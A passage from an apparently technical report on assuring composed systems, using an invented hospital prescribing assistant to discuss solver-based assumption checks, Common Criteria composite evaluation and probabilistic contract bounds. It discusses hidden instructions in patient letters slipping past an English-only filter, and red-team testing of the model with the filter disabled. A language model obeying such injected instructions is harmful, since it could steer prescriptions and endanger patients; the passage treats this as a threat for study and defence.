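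Finally, suppliers may have tested different combinations of component versions. Suppose the filter's supplier tested version 2.3 with the model's November 2025 release, while the model's supplier tested the March 2026 release behind filter 2.1. Both test reports are accurate, but the hospital runs filter 2.3 with the March release, a pair nobody has tested.

### From three entries to a check

The team had asked the retriever's supplier what it assumes about patients' records. The team records the answer as a new entry, R2: "Every letter that the retriever returns reaches the model." Before comparing R2 with the filter's two entries, the team has to agree on a vocabulary, because "text", "letter" and "document" might mean the same thing or three different things. The team decides that each condition will describe a single letter, using the true-or-false variables *returned*, *reaches model*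 and *filtered*, and the variable *language*. A variable for weight would be called *weight in kilograms*, so that anyone who thinks in pounds has to convert the figure before writing an entry.

The entries then become conditions on these variables:

| Entry | Prose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | All text reaching the model passes through the filter. | If *reaches model*, then *filtered* |
| F2 | The text is in English. | If *filtered*, then *language* is English |
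| R2 | Every letter that the retriever returns reaches the model. | If *returned*, then *reaches model* |

Even this small translation required the team to interpret F2, which does not specify which text has to be in English. They took it to mean the text that the filter screens.

Next, the team runs a solver, a program that looks for values that make every condition true. It finds a solution in which the retriever returns a letter in English, the filter screens it and the model receives it, so the three entries are consistent. The medical records office then reports that some of the returned letters are in Spanish, and the team adds this as H1: "*returned*, and *language* is Spanish". Now there is no solution, because R2 implies that the Spanish letter reaches the model, F1 implies that it passed through the filter, and F2 implies that it is in English.

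Knowing only that something conflicts is little help in a register of several hundred entries. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that cannot all hold together. For solvers that can't return one, *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes removing conditions one at a time and testing again. The same method can trim a core by removing conditions that aren't needed for the conflict.

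Suppose the team's list also includes M2, the assumption that the patient is an adult. The other assumptions still conflict without M2, so the team leaves it out. Removing F1 makes the conflict disappear, so the team puts it back, and the same happens with F2, R2 and H1. These four assumptions conflict only when all of them are present. But a large register may contain other conflicts, so the team has to run the solver again after each repair.

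The team could resolve the conflict by dropping any one of the four statements. Dropping F1 would let Spanish letters bypass the filter, which removes the protection. Dropping F2 would require a filter that its supplier had tested on Spanish. Dropping R2 would allow the team to hold the letters back, but the doctor would then need a warning that part of the record is missing. Translating letters before they enter the index would make H1 false, but the translation program would be a new component with its own assumptions. The solver cannot choose among these repairs because the choice depends on how each would affect patients.

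Researchers have tried to automate the translation from prose. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, which produces five independent formal versions of each requirement and uses a solver to check whether they are equivalent. If they are not, the solver returns a case where their results differ, such as a particular temperature, and a language model uses it to rewrite the requirement with explicit boundaries. For M2, a useful case might be a patient who turns 18 today. VERIMED treats a requirement as unambiguous if all five versions are equivalent, but this does not rule out ambiguity, since repeated attempts by the same model may share a misreading.

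Another system, SAT-LLM, combines a language model with a solver to find conflicting requirements. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it did better than ChatGPT alone, finding about four-fifths of the conflicts with no false alarms. A team could therefore take its warnings seriously, but some requirements may still conflict even when it reports nothing.

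### How much of the hospital's work remains covered

The solver shows that some letters cause a conflict. To decide whether that matters, the team needs to know how many questions the components were not designed to handle. Suppose doctors ask 1,000 questions a week. The filter covers the 900 whose documents are all in English, and the model covers the 800 about adults.

The two percentages do not determine how many questions both components cover. The filter excludes 100 questions and the model excludes 200. If all 100 of the filter's exclusions concern children, the model has already excluded them, and both components cover 800 questions. If none of them do, the exclusions add up to 300 and only 700 questions remain. The true figure may lie anywhere from 700 to 800, so the team has to count:

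| | All documents in English | Some document in another language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Under 18 | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The assistant covers 740 questions, or 74 per cent. Multiplying 90 per cent by 80 per cent would give 72 per cent, which is correct only if language and age are unrelated. In this hospital, children's records are more likely to include a document in another language.

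The same reasoning applies to any number of components. At best, coverage equals that of the narrowest component. At worst, every component excludes different questions, and coverage is 100 per cent minus the sum of the exclusions, or zero if that sum reaches 100 per cent. Five components that each cover 90 per cent of questions together cover between 50 and 90 per cent. With ten, the lower limit is zero. A team that knows only the suppliers' separate percentages can promise no more than the lower limit.

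The table also shows how many more questions the contracts would cover after each improvement. A filter that handled every language would add only 60, because the other 40 in that column concern children and the model would still exclude them. A model suitable for children would add 160. A covered question can still get a wrong answer.

### Checking a whole case with rules

The Spanish letter involved four statements that the team chose by hand. A full assurance case, which is a safety case that may also argue for security or reliability, can contain hundreds. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, borrow a simple example of a case that contradicts itself. The case argues that a student called Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that he has had no accidents, but a testimonial offered as evidence mentions a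 minor one. A check of the diagram's structure would miss this contradiction, because every box could still have support beneath it.

Their method works on cases written in Assurance 2.0, the approach that DeepMind's reviewers used. For each statement, the case's author enters an object, a property and an environment in the ASCE software. The statement "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" contains all three. A plug-in then converts the case into answer-set programming, a form of logic programming that can handle general rules with exceptions, and the s(CASP) reasoning program checks it for violations.

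Engineers have to write the rules. A consistency rule lists properties that an object cannot have together. The conflict between "safe" and "hazardous" is obvious, but it takes knowledge of the field to see one between "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". Other rules detect gaps. In the case for ArduCopter, software for small drones, one rule required every assessment to be complete. The program reported that the security assessment had no statement that it was complete, and showed the reasoning behind this result.

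The researchers also applied their approach to avionics and nuclear cases and report positive feedback from the people who write and evaluate them. They do not say how many conflicts the program found, missed or reported wrongly, so the study shows that the check can run on realistic cases but not how reliable it is. The program catches only combinations that somebody has listed. In the ArduCopter example, the environment is a single label, so a program could check whether two suppliers used the same label, but could not detect that "adult wards" and "English letters" overlap by 74 per cent.

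*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the standard for Goal Structuring Notation into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a program can reason about. The ontology has 468 assertions and 58 rules, and supports checking whether the contexts or assumptions of connected modules are consistent. If someone marks an assumption as untrue, a rule also marks the elements that depend on it as untrue. The reverse does not happen automatically, which is sensible because a claim can fail even when its assumptions hold.

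Such a rule would help the hospital most after someone has found a conflict. Once the team marked F2 as untrue, it could see which claims it could no longer support, but somebody would still have to discover the Spanish letters. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues evaluated the ontology against design criteria, a list of questions it should be able to answer, and community feedback. These evaluations test how well the ontology represents the standard, but give little evidence of how many real conflicts it would catch.

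### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the prose without anyone first agreeing on variables or writing rules. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, which covered two automotive systems, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, such as whether the structure was sound and whether the argument could withstand criticism. With three styles of prompt and five runs of each combination, the test produced 960 reviews.

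The infusion pump's case contained two different claims labelled G3. One stated that the designers had mitigated the risk of overdose, and had no support. The other stated the same about underdose, and did have support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported claim. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, which was wrong for the underdose claim. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicated labels in one review, but none of the models did so consistently. The models also sometimes missed claims explicitly marked as unfinished, and they faulted cases for relying on outside documents they had not been given.

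The models' scores were similar on average but differed on individual cases. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Without an answer key, Yu and colleagues could not calculate what share of the faults the models missed, so one of them rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1, the best performer, produced reviews that averaged about 1.2 for informativeness but only 2.7 for usefulness, so a detailed review can look more valuable than it is.

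All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The hospital's team could already safely use a model to suggest pairs of entries that conflict, because a person can look up the two entries, or the team can write them as conditions and run the solver. The team has no comparable way to check the result when a model finds no conflicts in the register.

### A consistent register can be false or incomplete

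Even a perfect search for contradictions would not show that the recorded assumptions are true or that every relevant fact has been recorded. The team's three entries were consistent before it added H1, although F2 was false in that hospital. Ariane 5 had the same weakness, because the supplier's specification contained no trajectory that could contradict the limit on horizontal bias. The search can find a false assumption only if someone has recorded a fact that contradicts it. Whoever writes a Security Target must also show that its statements are consistent, but a buyer still needs evidence that they are true at its own site.

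Missing assumptions are harder to find, because a solver has nothing to compare. No entry in the hospital's register covers timing, for example, so none can conflict with a message that arrives late. Adler and Klaes suggest that a supplier could argue why its list of assumptions is complete. A reviewer could then at least challenge that argument.

Hazard analysis can reveal missing assumptions. For each connection between components, the team can ask what would happen if a message were missing, late, wrong or about a different patient. If a patient could be hurt and no entry rules the event out, the team has found an unstated assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers have to repeat the analysis as the design changes, because a remedy can itself be dangerous. If engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must consider how that system might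 fail. The hospital's translation program would solve the conflict over Spanish letters, but it could mistranslate a dose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that modern notations allow some automated checks, but say the process as a whole needs human skill and experience.

A checklist can make the search more systematic. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle's development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and subdivides each phase. It then examines the parts under six headings adapted from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The aim is a complete set of safety arguments. An empty heading reveals a gap, but assumptions may still be missing under a heading that has entries. For example, "environment" might prompt the hospital to describe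 its wards and computer network without anyone thinking about the language of the letters.

Reviewers can also search for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. "Some letters are in Spanish" is a defeater for the claim that the filter stops hidden instructions. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported early results from two systems, where language models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such approaches promising but notes that they have limited coverage and rely on human judgement.

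That judgement varies a great deal. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for two industrial cases, an adaptive cruise control and the protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had rated how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where and why. They gave the same "why" rating to 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters, which is no better than chance. Across all ratings, agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

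Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters that the experts had rated alike. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.84 out of 1. The classifier makes ratings more uniform, but the ratings measure how specific and reasonable a doubt sounds. A specific doubt may still be unfounded, and a high score for the listed defeaters doesn't show whether others are missing. The paper also cites Graydon's argument that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

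People who analyse hazards, run tests and monitor a system in use often work from different assumptions, according to a University of York article on world models for safe autonomy. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose to tie these activities together with causal models of the environment and the system. They recommend such models as a basis for more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* sets out a formal, machine-checkable version that combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causes.

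The hospital could apply the idea by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For example, the language of a letter affects whether the filter notices a hidden instruction, which affects the model's draft, which affects what the doctor prescribes. For each arrow that enters a component from outside, the team would look for an entry in the register. An arrow without an entry suggests a missing assumption, and two entries that require different values for the same cause are in conflict. The diagram would also show that the patient's country of birth may influence both the language of the letters and the units of weight in them, so F2 and C2 could fail for the same patient. But the team can only draw arrows from causes it has thought of. If nobody knows that the calculator copies comments from the patient's record, the diagram will have no arrow from those comments to the model.

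## How the Common Criteria compose evaluated components

Even if the hospital's team compares its entries carefully, it still has to rely on each supplier's claim that a component does what its guarantee states. Buyers of security products can ask for an independent evaluation, in which an evaluator examines the product and a certification body reviews the findings and issues a certificate. If the product later becomes a component of a larger one, the composition rules of the Common Criteria determine how much of the earlier evaluation still counts.

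Without rules for composition, each evaluation is independent of the others. The Common Criteria give the example of an operating system that needs a firewall in its environment. The operating system's evaluator assumes that a firewall is there, whether or not anyone has evaluated a suitable one.

### What a certificate leaves to the buyer

In a Security Target, the developer pairs every assumption with at least one objective for the operational environment, such as training the users. Each of these objectives must trace back to an assumption, a threat or a security policy, so the developer can't make demands of the buyer that serve no stated purpose.

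The evaluator checks this reasoning but does not evaluate the buyer's site, so the result is conditional. If the product meets its requirements and the buyer achieves the objectives for the environment, the product and environment together counter the threats listed in the Security Target. The Common Criteria advise buyers to check that the listed threats match their own, that their sites meet the objectives or can be made to, and that their staff follow the developer's guidance. A buyer who fails any of these checks cannot rely on the certificate.

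An integrator is also a buyer, but much of the environment it has to check consists of other components. If a chip's Security Target requires the environment to protect secret keys, the maker of a bank card that uses the chip has to check mainly whether the card's own software protects them.

### Layers, networks and embedded parts

The Common Criteria distinguish three ways of connecting components. In the layered model, a dependent component sits on top of a base component and uses its functions. The base must not need anything from the dependent component, which must not modify the base. The main example is a smart card, where one company's software runs on another company's chip. An application on a personal computer similarly depends on the operating system, which may identify users and keep the application's memory separate from that of other programs.

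In the network model, two components communicate over a channel, as when an application looks up its users on a separate directory server. The integrator must clearly describe how the security of each component depends on the other. Both components must help protect the channel, and neither may influence the other by any other route. One component may still send critical data to the other, wrongly assuming that the other will protect it, or a hidden channel may leak cryptographic keys.

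The embedded model covers parts that work inside a larger product, such as a software library. Usually nothing separates the library from the rest of the product, so either could bypass or change the other's security functions.

The Common Criteria provide evaluation rules only for the layered model. For networks and embedded parts, they list concerns that an integrator should consider but give the evaluator no specific method.

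In the invented prescribing assistant, the dose calculator and the software platform fit the layered model well, because the calculator runs on the platform and the platform needs nothing from it. The input filter and the language model are closer to a network, especially once the language model's earlier drafts go back through the filter. The layered model is harder to justify if the team treats the language model as the base and everything the hospital has built around it as the dependent component, because the language model calls the dose calculator, which would be in the layer above. In the software, the language model only writes a request and the platform runs the calculator, but the language model's recommendation still depends on the calculator's answer, so an evaluator could reasonably reject the layered model here.

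### The 2026 edition of the standard

The governments behind the Common Criteria and the standards body ISO publish the same text under different names. In May 2026, ISO published the fifth editions of ISO/IEC 15408-1, which sets out the general model, and ISO/IEC 15408-3, which covers the evidence that evaluators need (ISO, 2026).

The composition rules have probably changed little. ISO (2025), the final draft of Part 1, lists the main changes as revised terminology, adjusted rules on claiming conformity with other documents, and corrections. Its table of contents keeps the three models and both methods of evaluating layered products. A developer still has to ask which edition its certification body uses.

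### Joining two evaluated products

If the base and the dependent component have each passed an evaluation, the developer can have them evaluated together under ACO, the class of requirements for composition. Schwarz, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy MILS*, describe its five parts:

1. Reliance information: The developer specifies which functions of the base the dependent component relies on.
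2. Development evidence: The evaluator compares this list with the description of the base's interfaces and looks for evidence that the base provides what the dependent component expects.
3. Composition rationale: The evaluator determines whether the base received an adequate evaluation and whether the product uses it in the configuration that was evaluated.
4. Interface testing: The developer tests the combined product and the interfaces on which the dependent component relies. The evaluator repeats some of these tests and adds others.
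5. Vulnerability analysis: The evaluator looks for weaknesses that the combination has created and tries to exploit them.

The first two parts resemble matching demands with guarantees in Kelly's modular safety cases. The evaluator also independently checks that the base was examined and that the combination withstands attack.

A developer can choose among three ready-made packages of these requirements, called composed assurance packages. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) names them CAP-A ("structurally composed"), CAP-B ("methodically composed") and CAP-C ("methodically composed, tested and reviewed"). Single products instead receive an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluator examined more evidence in greater depth, not that the product has more security functions. Schwarz and colleagues explain that CAP-C requires each component to have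 an evaluation at EAL4 or above.

Evaluators rate attackers by attack potential, which reflects the expertise, time, equipment and knowledge of the product that an attack would take. The ratings rise from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. ACO provides assurance only up to Enhanced-Basic, and this limit applies to all three packages. Schwarz and colleagues attribute it to the development evidence, which contains too little information about the base's design for the evaluator to search for weaknesses that a stronger attacker might find. Even if two components had each withstood stronger attacks, the product composed from them would have assurance only up to Enhanced-Basic.

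The packages suit only products that consist almost entirely of evaluated components. If the integrator has to write a lot of software to connect them, that unevaluated software may have its own weaknesses. The evaluator must also assess each pair of base and dependent components, so three bases and four dependent components could require 12 assessments.

### Building on an evaluated base

Smart cards for payments and digital signatures have to resist attackers with High potential, so their makers needed another method, called composite evaluation. Only the base must already have passed an evaluation. The evaluator then examines the dependent component as part of the finished product, which receives an ordinary assurance level and can claim resistance to such attackers. The additional requirements appear in the 2022 Common Criteria as COMP. They developed from guidance shared by European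 certification bodies, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018).

The evaluator of the whole product needs to know how people attacked the base and how well it held up, but the base's maker will not want to publish that. In composite evaluation, the base's evaluator therefore prepares a shortened technical report for the evaluator of the whole product. It identifies the base and its evaluated configuration, outlines its design, summarises the attacks tried against it, and gives enough detail to reproduce the attacks that the rest of the product must help to prevent. The Joint Interpretation Library restricts who receives it:

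| Document about the base | Developer of the dependent component | Integrator | Evaluator and certification body for the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security Target | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report on attacks and tests | No | No | Yes |

The developer must be able to work without the last of these documents. The user guidance must therefore also include everything the dependent component has to do to keep the base secure, specifically enough for the developer to follow and for an evaluator to check. For example, a chip's guidance might require the card's software to test the chip's state and switch on its protective functions at every start. Developers may depart from such an instruction only if they explain why the product is still secure.

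The evaluator then has five tasks:

- Check that the Security Targets of the base and the whole product are consistent.
- Confirm that the product contains the evaluated versions of both components, with the prescribed settings.
- Check that the dependent component follows the base's guidance.
- Test the components together on the real product, because a simulated chip may not reveal how a real one responds to tampering.
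- Attack the product as a whole.

The attacks may reveal a weakness without showing which component caused it. An evaluator can then ask for samples of the base that accept the evaluator's own test software, and attack the base without the protection that the dependent component normally adds. If the evaluator finds a new weakness in the base, they report it to the certification body for the whole product, which raises it with the body that certified the base.

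### Comparing the two Security Targets

The consistency check is the part of composite evaluation most like the hospital team's work on its register. The developer first drafts a Security Target for the whole product without regard to the base's Security Target, then compares the two.

The developer first separates the base's security functions into those the product uses and those it does not. The Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of a chip that offers three encryption methods (RSA, AES and elliptic-curve cryptography), protection against tampering, and limits on what some of its functions can do. If a card uses everything except AES, its developer can leave AES out of the comparison. The card's software calls some of the used functions directly, such as RSA, while others, such as tamper protection, defend the whole card without being called. The second kind is easy to forget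 because it may not match any single function in the card's own Security Target.

The evaluator checks that the developer has assigned every function of the base to one of these groups. The dependent component may rely only on functions that were part of the base's evaluation. If it uses none of them, the two products are connected technically but not for security purposes, and no composite evaluation is needed.

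For the functions that remain, compatibility depends on details such as key length. If the card needs 2,048-bit RSA keys, it is compatible with a chip that offers both 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys, but not with a chip limited to 1,024 bits, even though both chips provide RSA.

The evaluator also compares the depth of the two evaluations. The base must already have met every evidence requirement that applies to the whole product. An EAL5 card can use an EAL6 chip, but if the chip was evaluated only at EAL4, the card's evaluator would be relying on evidence that nobody has gathered. Contract formulas do not include this check, because in them a guarantee is either true or false, regardless of how well it has been tested.

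Finally, the developer sorts the base's objectives for its environment into three groups.

Irrelevant objectives (IrOE) need no further action in the composite's Security Target. They usually concern how the maker develops and manufactures the base, and the base's certificate already covers this.

Objectives fulfilled by the composite (CfPOE) match a security objective of the whole product. In the Joint Interpretation Library's example, the chip's maker requires the software to treat sensitive user data, especially cryptographic keys, as its application demands. The card's Security Target has an objective to keep the private signature key secret, even from attackers with High attack potential. If this key is the only sensitive data on the card, the card's objective fulfils the chip's. But if the card also stored a patient's medical notes, keeping the key secret would meet only part of the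 chip maker's requirement.

All other objectives are significant (SgOE). The developer must include them and the assumptions behind them in the composite product's Security Target, unless the Security Target already contains equivalents. The product's buyer must then achieve them. The evaluator checks that none of them contradicts the product's own objectives for its environment.

In safety-case terms, the composite discharges the CfPOE objectives, and the SgOE objectives lead to remaining assumptions. The sorting makes it hard for an assumption to be overlooked between two suppliers, because the developer must assign each of the base's objectives to a category and an outsider checks the result. But it doesn't catch conditions that the base's maker never wrote down.

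### How old an evaluation may be

A chip that withstood every known attack three years ago may be vulnerable to newer ones. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's 2018 rules, the certification body generally asks for a reassessment if the report on attacks against the base is more than 18 months old when the evaluator submits the full results of attacks on the whole product. The base's evaluator can renew the vulnerability analysis, or the body that certified the base can confirm that the results still hold.

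If a product has several layers, the 18-month limit is measured from the oldest report. Suppose a chip's report dates from January 2025 and the report on the operating system above it from January 2026. If a company adds a payment application and submits its results in September 2026, the operating system's report is only eight months old, but the chip's is 20 months old and needs a reassessment. The certification body may also ask for a reassessment earlier if attack methods have changed substantially.

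The 2022 Common Criteria leave the time limit to each certification scheme. EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme for IT products, builds on the Common Criteria. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024), the regulation behind EUCC refers to the international standards without specifying a version, so transition rules were needed. A manufacturer applying under EUCC should therefore take both the edition and the time limit from the scheme's current documents, not from the 2018 text.

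### A comparison for aircraft

Schwarz and colleagues compared the two methods for EURO-MILS, an EU-funded project begun in 2012. The project worked on systems that run several programs on one computer but keep them in separate partitions, so that a fault or an intruder in one cannot affect the others. One of its cases was a security gateway for aircraft. The researchers wanted to avoid evaluating these systems from scratch after every change. They think the effort of evaluating a system as a single block grows exponentially with its complexity, but they offer no measurements.

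Their comparison is based on version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, which preceded the 2022 edition:

| | ACO packages | Composite evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Components with an earlier evaluation | Base and dependent component | Base |
| Additional software and hardware | Almost none | Any amount |
| Main object of the new evaluation | The interfaces between the components | The whole product |
| Strongest attacker considered | Enhanced-Basic | High |
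| When developers need the base's security details | When they join the components | Early in the design |
| Result | A CAP level | An ordinary assurance level |

The ACO packages make it easier to replace a component late in a project, because each component's developer can work independently. But the researchers judged CAP-C roughly comparable to EAL4, and thought EAL5 was a better match for the most safety-critical aircraft systems. They also found it hard to describe a partitioning system as a list of functions that other programs call, since its main service is to keep those programs apart. Composite evaluation can account for this service by examining the system's architecture, so they chose it for the gateway.

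They warned, however, that "assembling a system from secure parts need not yield a secure system". The hospital's team met the same problem in its safety case, where every component could meet its guarantee and the recommendation still harm a patient. Composite evaluation addresses this by requiring tests and attacks on the complete product. ACO also tests the combination, but Schwarz and colleagues point out that it assumes new weaknesses arise only at the interfaces.

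The evaluator does not have to repeat the attacks on the base, but part of the effort this saves goes into checking the design and testing the components together. The project's case studies are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the method saved in practice.

Neither ACO nor composite evaluation fully met the needs of the EURO-MILS project. The researchers also wanted to reuse evaluations of dependent components, so that a company could add a new filter to the gateway without repeating all the work. ACO accepts two evaluated components but covers attack potential only up to Enhanced-Basic. Composite evaluation covers higher attack potential but is designed for a dependent component that has not yet been evaluated. The 2022 Common Criteria allow an evaluator to do less work if both components have passed an evaluation, but the composite tasks remain compulsory.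 EURO-MILS began to develop a third method, based on proof that the components do not interfere with one another.

### Three obligations of the model's supplier

Suppose that the hospital's model supplier had obtained a certificate for its March 2026 release, and that the hospital wanted one for the whole prescribing assistant. Suppose also that an evaluator accepted the language model as the base. In this invented example, the model's Security Target contains three objectives for its environment:

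| Objective for the model's environment | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff of the supplier can change the model's weights before delivery. | Irrelevant (IrOE) | The model's certificate covers the supplier's development and delivery. |
| No text reaching the model contains hidden instructions. | Fulfilled by the composite (CfPOE) | The assistant includes the input filter, and its own Security Target requires it to stop hidden instructions. |
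| Only trustworthy administrators can change the model's settings. | Significant (SgOE) | No component can make an administrator trustworthy. |

Labelling the objective about the weights "irrelevant" means only that the hospital has no further work to do on it, because the hospital relies on the model's certificate. The name is misleading, since nothing else in the safety case would matter much if someone had tampered with the weights before delivery.

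The objective about hidden instructions stays in its group only while the input filter is part of the product under evaluation. If the filter's supplier withholds its evidence, the filter becomes part of the environment and the objective becomes significant, although the software has not changed. Even inside the evaluated product, the filter needs the hospital's letters to be in English. The hospital would have to add an objective to keep out letters in other languages, or have the filter evaluated on them.

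The assistant's Security Target includes the objective about administrators and the corresponding assumption. A second hospital that bought the assistant would find the condition in the assistant's documents without having to read the model's.

### What would have to change for AI components

The example assumes that the language model has already been evaluated under the Common Criteria, which the hospital would need before it could start. The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's governance documents do not give a second evaluator the certified configuration, list of obligations and confidential report on attacks that such an evaluation would provide. A hospital whose supplier has no certificate could have the whole assistant evaluated at once, but the evaluator would then need the supplier's evidence about the model. Without it, the evaluator would have to treat the model as part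 of the environment.

A certificate could also cover the wrong functions. A supplier might obtain one for authenticating customers and encrypting their messages, which wouldn't help the hospital argue that the model ignores hidden instructions. The rule against relying on functions outside the evaluation would stop the hospital from citing the certificate as evidence for that claim. Without the rule, a reader could easily assume that a "certified model" had been evaluated for much more than it was.

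#### Updates

A certificate applies to one version. If a supplier changes the base, the body that certified it assesses the change, and the certification body for the whole product then decides how it affects that product. This is manageable for a chip whose design stays the same for years. The supplier of a hosted language model may replace it several times in that period, and each replacement can alter the model's response to almost any text, so the change would be hard to classify as minor.

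The hospital would at least need to know which version it was running. For smart cards, the integrator's records show which versions went into the product, and the Joint Interpretation Library recommends that the product itself also report its version numbers. A model that runs on the hospital's own servers could meet a similar requirement, since the team can compare a checksum of its weights with that of the certified version, but for a model on the supplier's servers the team has only the version name.

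The 18-month limit could also be too long for language models. It suits a field where certification bodies maintain a shared list of attack methods and can tell when the list has changed substantially. Buhl and colleagues noted that users keep finding new ways to prompt a model. A new way of hiding instructions in a letter might spread within days. The rule on early reassessment would then matter more than the time limit, but someone would have to decide which new prompts count as a substantial change.

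#### Text as an interface

An ACO evaluator can examine a chip's interface because the chip's developer can list the commands it accepts and the answers it may return. The equivalent list for the hospital's model would have one entry, "text". The developer could still write down what the assistant relies on, such as drafts that agree with the passages supplied. But interface testing would cover only a tiny share of the possible texts, and a short description of the interface would give the evaluator little help in deciding where to look for weaknesses.

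Composite evaluation fits better, because the evaluator attacks the finished assistant and depends less heavily on a complete description of the interface. The hospital could also copy the samples that accept test software by giving an evaluator direct access to the model, to send it hidden instructions with the filter switched off. The filter is a second defence if the model resists those instructions, but the only one if the model obeys them, which would make the filter's failure on a Spanish letter much more serious.

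The requirement for specific guidance would be harder to meet. A chip maker can prescribe a start-up test, and an evaluator can look for it in the code. The supplier of a language model might advise customers to "use clear instructions" or "review important outputs", but an evaluator could not tell from the assistant's design whether the hospital had followed this advice. A checkable version might require the platform to withhold each recommendation until a named doctor has opened the passages it is based on.

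#### Harm without an attacker

The Common Criteria mainly address the protection of information and equipment from unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised changes and loss of use. They can cover risks from accidents as well as attackers. In its 2025 draft, ISO says that people may apply the standard to other areas of IT, but does not claim that it works there. ISO also warns that evaluating irrelevant properties or unsuitable products can give meaningless results.

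The prescribing assistant can harm a patient even if nobody has gained unauthorised access or changed any data. The retriever might miss the warning in the kidney guideline, or the model might combine two correct passages into bad advice. A Security Target that covered only hidden instructions and dishonest administrators could omit both failures and still be complete by its own standards. The hospital would need to identify them in its hazard analysis and argue in its safety case that they are unlikely enough.

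The hospital could still use the sorting method for safety conditions unrelated to security. The language model's assumption that the patient is an adult would be significant because no component ensures it, so it would go into the safety case for the whole assistant. The dose calculator's need for a weight in kilograms would also be significant until the planned conversion program is in place, after which it would count as fulfilled by the assistant. No certification body would check this sorting, so the hospital would have to find a reviewer who did not write the register and has seen how the wards record a patient's weight.

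## Combining claims that hold only with some probability

An evaluator who sent hidden instructions to the hospital's language model would probably find that it ignored most of them and followed a few. Exact checks on tool calls, like those of Xiao and colleagues, cannot establish whether a draft is sound, so the model's supplier can offer only a success rate from tests. The contract then takes the form "when A holds, G holds with probability p", and the hospital's team has to work out what several such contracts guarantee when combined.

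### From a supplier's tests to the hospital's questions

Suppose the filter's supplier reports that when all the documents for a question are in English, the text reaching the model is clean with probability 0.98. In the invented hospital, 900 of the 1,000 weekly questions meet that condition. The supplier has promised nothing about the other 100, so the team has to allow for the worst:

1. G can hold when A holds or when A fails, so P(G) = P(G and A) + P(G and not A).
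2. The contract makes P(G and A) at least p × P(A).
3. P(G and not A) might be zero.
4. Therefore P(G) is at least p × P(A).

For the filter, this gives 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. If the supplier's rate is exact, the true figure lies between 0.882 and 0.982, depending on what happens with the other 100 questions.

The team can apply the rule again to the next component. Ignoring the patients' ages for now, suppose the model's drafts are sound with probability 0.95 when the text is clean. Then at least 0.95 × 0.882, or about 84 per cent, of all drafts are sound. This bound holds even if the filter and the model do not fail independently, provided that 0.95 is the right rate for this hospital's clean texts. But the supplier measured that rate on other texts, which may have been shorter or simpler. A model that always succeeds on easy texts and always fails on hard ones could score 0.95 in the supplier's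 test and much less on a ward with more hard texts.

A rate also needs a unit, such as per hidden instruction or per letter. If a filter catches 98 per cent of hidden instructions and one letter in 100 contains one, 99.98 per cent of letters are clean when they reach the model. Both figures are correct, but the higher one holds only if attacks stay that rare.

### When every part has to work

Suppliers who test separately usually know how often their own part works, but not how often it works when the others do. If the system needs every part to work, the parts' failure rates add up in the worst case. For n parts, the probability that all of them work is therefore at least the sum of their individual probabilities of working minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

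For parts that each work with probability 0.99:

| Number of parts | Guaranteed probability that all work | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

A guarantee of zero means that the separate rates cannot rule out the system failing on every question, because each of the 100 parts might fail on a different hundredth of them. With three or ten parts, a team gains almost nothing by assuming independence, which raises the guarantee by less than half a percentage point.

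The hospital can now take patients' ages into account again. Of its 1,000 questions, 740 concern adults and involve only English documents. The filter fails on up to 2 per cent of the 900 English questions, or 18, all of which may be among the 740. The model fails on up to 5 per cent of the questions that concern adults and have clean text, which is at most 40. The contracts therefore guarantee sound drafts for at least 740 − 18 − 40 = 682 questions, or about 68 per cent, although neither supplier reported a rate below 95 per cent.

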